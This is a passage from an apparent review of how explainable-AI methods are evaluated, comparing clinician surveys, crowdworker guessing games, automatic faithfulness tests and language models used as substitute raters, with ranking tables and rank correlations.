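The apparent reversal between experts and lay people may have nothing to do with expertise, because the purpose of the explanation, the measure and the subject matter also differed. The lay participants took a test, while the clinicians gave opinions about a toy example in a half-hour interview. The lay participants were also learning a general rule, whereas a clinician wants to know about a particular patient. Comparing a case with a slightly altered one is a good way to learn where a rule's boundary lies. But one interviewee objected that a counterfactual draws attention to an imaginary patient, and asked why the system should pick that one out of endless possibilities. Someone who has just been refused a loan, however, might want that kind of imaginary case.

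The clinicians' preference was also less firm than a ranking suggests. They liked that they could grasp feature-importance scores at a glance, but one found them "not believable" for a complex decision. Two said they already knew this kind of explanation and might be biased towards it. Some found rules more convincing, though two doubted that anyone could use a long list of them on the spot.

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 American practitioners, 78 percent of them nurses. The model under discussion read a patient's admission notes and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Participants saw one example each of four methods:

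- LIME, which highlighted influential words
- highlights taken from the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much it draws on each word
- the notes of similar patients
- a written rationale

Fifteen participants liked the written rationales best, 12 chose LIME, and nobody chose the attention highlights.

The results of all three studies are compatible with the clinicians having the same order of preference. Feature importance beat every alternative except a written rationale, which the nurses preferred. The Dutch clinicians and the doctors in Pavia preferred feature importance, but they were not offered a written rationale. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies may come from differences in the methods they offered.

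The winning rationales deserve some suspicion because GPT-4 wrote them from the admission notes and the predicted outcome, without access to how the prediction model had worked. They could describe how that model reached its prediction only by luck. LIME, by contrast, tests how the model responds to altered notes, and the attention highlights come from inside the model. Participants complained that the attention highlights picked out words like "of" and "with". That complaint is fair if the highlights are misleading, but if the model did rely on those words, the clinicians penalised the method for revealing a problem with the model. Hou and Wang also removed obviously incorrect content from the examples in advance, so participants never saw a rationale that was badly wrong.

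The ranking of explanation methods may depend as much on what raters are asked as on who they are. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heat maps and other feature-importance methods often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both. If that pattern is real, a hospital would choose heat maps based on its doctors' opinions but might choose examples based on their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence fragile, and they rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The studies also compared different methods on different tasks, so nobody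 has yet shown that the ranking changes within a single experiment.

### Crowds against automatic tests

Automatic tests are the cheapest substitute for human raters, but they can rank methods very differently. In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) recruited about 3,200 crowdworkers to play a guessing game. Each worker first saw only the 5 percent of an image's pixels that a heat-map method ranked most important. If the worker couldn't name the food or animal, more pixels appeared. A method did well if people could recognise the subject early.

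The researchers compared Grad-CAM with three methods that use gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel. The vanilla gradients method uses them unmodified, SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation produces a sharper map that emphasises edges. The comparison also included a random ordering of pixels.

In the automatic tests, a model took the place of the worker. Two tests removed the most important pixels first, so a good method should make accuracy fall quickly. The other two kept those pixels and removed the rest, so a good method should keep accuracy high. Each test had a version that retrained the model on the damaged images, to reduce the effect of the damage itself. These are the rankings for photographs of food, with rank correlations calculated from them:

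| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Vanilla gradients | Random | Correlation with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Keep pixels, same model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Keep pixels, retrain | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Remove pixels, same model | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.0 |
| Remove pixels, retrain | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |

No automatic test ranked all the explanation methods in the same order as the crowd, for either food or animals. The largest disagreement was over Grad-CAM, which the crowd ranked first and one automatic test ranked below random pixels.

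Lu and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as the ground truth and grade the automatic tests against it. That is reasonable if the aim is to find maps in which people can recognise things, but the result is not a ranking of faithfulness. They point out that a model may recognise an aeroplane partly by the sky behind it. A faithful map would then reveal a lot of sky, and workers would be slow to guess the answer. Grad-CAM also has an advantage in this task that is unrelated to the model, because its coarse maps reveal connected patches, and a patch of a cat is easier to recognise than scattered dots.

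The crowd's ranking was very stable. For food, it was the same with about 450 judgments as with 15,000. For animals, SmoothGrad and vanilla gradients swapped places in the smallest sample, where they scored 0.624 and 0.622. We would expect this from the order condition, since small errors can only reorder methods that are nearly tied.

Crowdworkers can also contribute to a ranking without judging the explanations. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, studied short descriptions of what makes a single unit in an image network respond, such as "dog". Earlier studies had shown people the images that activated the unit most and asked whether the description fitted. A description that is too broad can pass that test, because "animal" fits every picture of a dog even if the unit ignores cats and horses. Oikarinen and colleagues instead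 asked workers whether each image contained the described thing, then calculated how well the answers correlated with the unit's activity across all kinds of images.

Spotting a dog takes no expertise, but ordinary mistakes can still ruin the result. Workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Taking the majority of three workers would still leave about 46 images wrongly marked. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to account for how rare the concept is. If 1 percent of images contain a lizard, the chance that one is really there is only about 6 percent when two of three workers report it, and about 75 percent when all three do.

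The study also used an image-recognition model to choose the most informative images to show. Together, these changes cut its estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions came from a method called Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted mix of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. It beat newer methods in which a language model writes the description, though crowd raters asked which description sounded better might well have preferred the language model's more fluent ones.

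### Language models as raters

Language models are now the most tempting substitutes for human raters because they can simulate any rater for a few cents. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 of them on versions of five published human studies. Each model answered many times, and the researchers compared its ranking with the human one using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse.

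| What the study compared | Human participants | Average correlation | Models with the exact human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ways of teaching a rule | Lay | 0.71 | 8 of 14 |
| No AI, AI with feature importance, AI with similar examples | Lay | 0.67 | 4 of 14 |
| Six ways of presenting a film recommendation | Lay | 0.76 | 0 of 14 |
| Three dashboards for improving a diabetes model | 70 healthcare professionals | 0.57 | 6 of 14 |
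| Cheap and costly plans for getting a loan | Lay | 0.51 | Not applicable |

The average correlations are all positive, but they overstate how well the models did. With only three conditions, a random order has a positive correlation half the time and is exactly right one time in six. Across the three studies with three conditions, the models got the exact order in 18 of 42 attempts, while guessing would get about seven. The models clearly learned something about human responses, but they got the order wrong more often than not.

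In the film study, people gave one of the six conditions an average of 3.94 out of 7, while the other five fell between 4.93 and 5.25. A model that ranked that condition last and the others at random would have an average correlation of about 0.43 with people's ranking. The loan study doesn't rank explanation methods. It shows that models' answers, like people's, indicate less willingness to follow a plan that requires bigger changes.

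The researchers also moved some unflattering results to an appendix. These came from a second version of the study with similar examples, in which the task was to identify someone's profession from a short biography. The models were already so accurate without explanations that explanations could add little, so their scores couldn't show which explanations help people. A model that is much better at the task than the real users is a poor stand-in for them, even if it understands the explanations well.

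The diabetes study matters most for oversight because it is the only one with professional participants. They used a dashboard to decide which training data to keep, then retrained the model. The dashboard came in three versions, showing facts about the data, the model, or both. The professionals did best with both, and six models put the three versions in the same order as the professionals' results. But for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus, two of the more capable models in the test, the correlation with that order was −0.5.

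Kenny and colleagues looked for the reasons in 420 of the models' proposals. About 21 percent contradicted the figures on the dashboard, and 16 percent misused the results of earlier attempts. The score was also crude, because the test set had only 116 patients. Getting one more of them right raised accuracy by nearly a percentage point, which can easily change the order of three similar dashboards. The human averages were close together too. The failure therefore can't be attributed to the participants' expertise, but four studies of lay people and one difficult study of professionals don't justify using a language model in place of a radiologist.

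The results support the order condition. Across 26 pairs of conditions, the models were more likely to reproduce the human order when humans showed a larger gap between the two conditions (correlation 0.54). Collecting more answers from the same model is less useful. One hundred responses recover about 93 percent of the comparisons in the model's final ranking, but that ranking may not match any human's.

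Human raters and Claude Opus ranked the two chat assistants differently. Humans gave the photo assistant 4.05 on average and the face assistant 4.01. Claude overrated them by 0.47 and 0.59, respectively. The difference between those errors, 0.12, is three times the gap between the human averages, so Claude put the face assistant first. GPT-5.1's errors were 0.22 and 0.24, close enough to keep the human order. The 0.04-point gap had no practical importance here, but the same errors could change which of two good explanation methods ranks higher.

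GPT-5.1's overall error was small, but its errors differed greatly between qualities. It rated the face assistant about three quarters of a point higher than people did for comprehensibility and coherence, but slightly lower for correctness and faithfulness. If it has the same bias elsewhere, it will favour fluent methods whenever the questionnaire is mainly about clarity.

Wardatzky and colleagues also had 14 language models rate their film explanations. The models' rankings correlated moderately with the human participants' rankings, though the scores often differed. If models are to stand in for people, it is better that they match on rankings than on scores. But neither the models nor the people reliably noticed invented facts.

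The retailer could still use a language model or a crowd to cut a dozen explanation methods to three or four. It should first remove any method that fails faithfulness tests on the fraud model itself, since the language model or crowd may rate those methods highest. It can then drop the methods that score far below the others and keep any that are nearly tied, because a modest error could have put those in the wrong order. Its analysts would have to compare the nearly tied methods by reviewing real payments, and with only three analysts, the retailer may never learn which of two similar methods is better.
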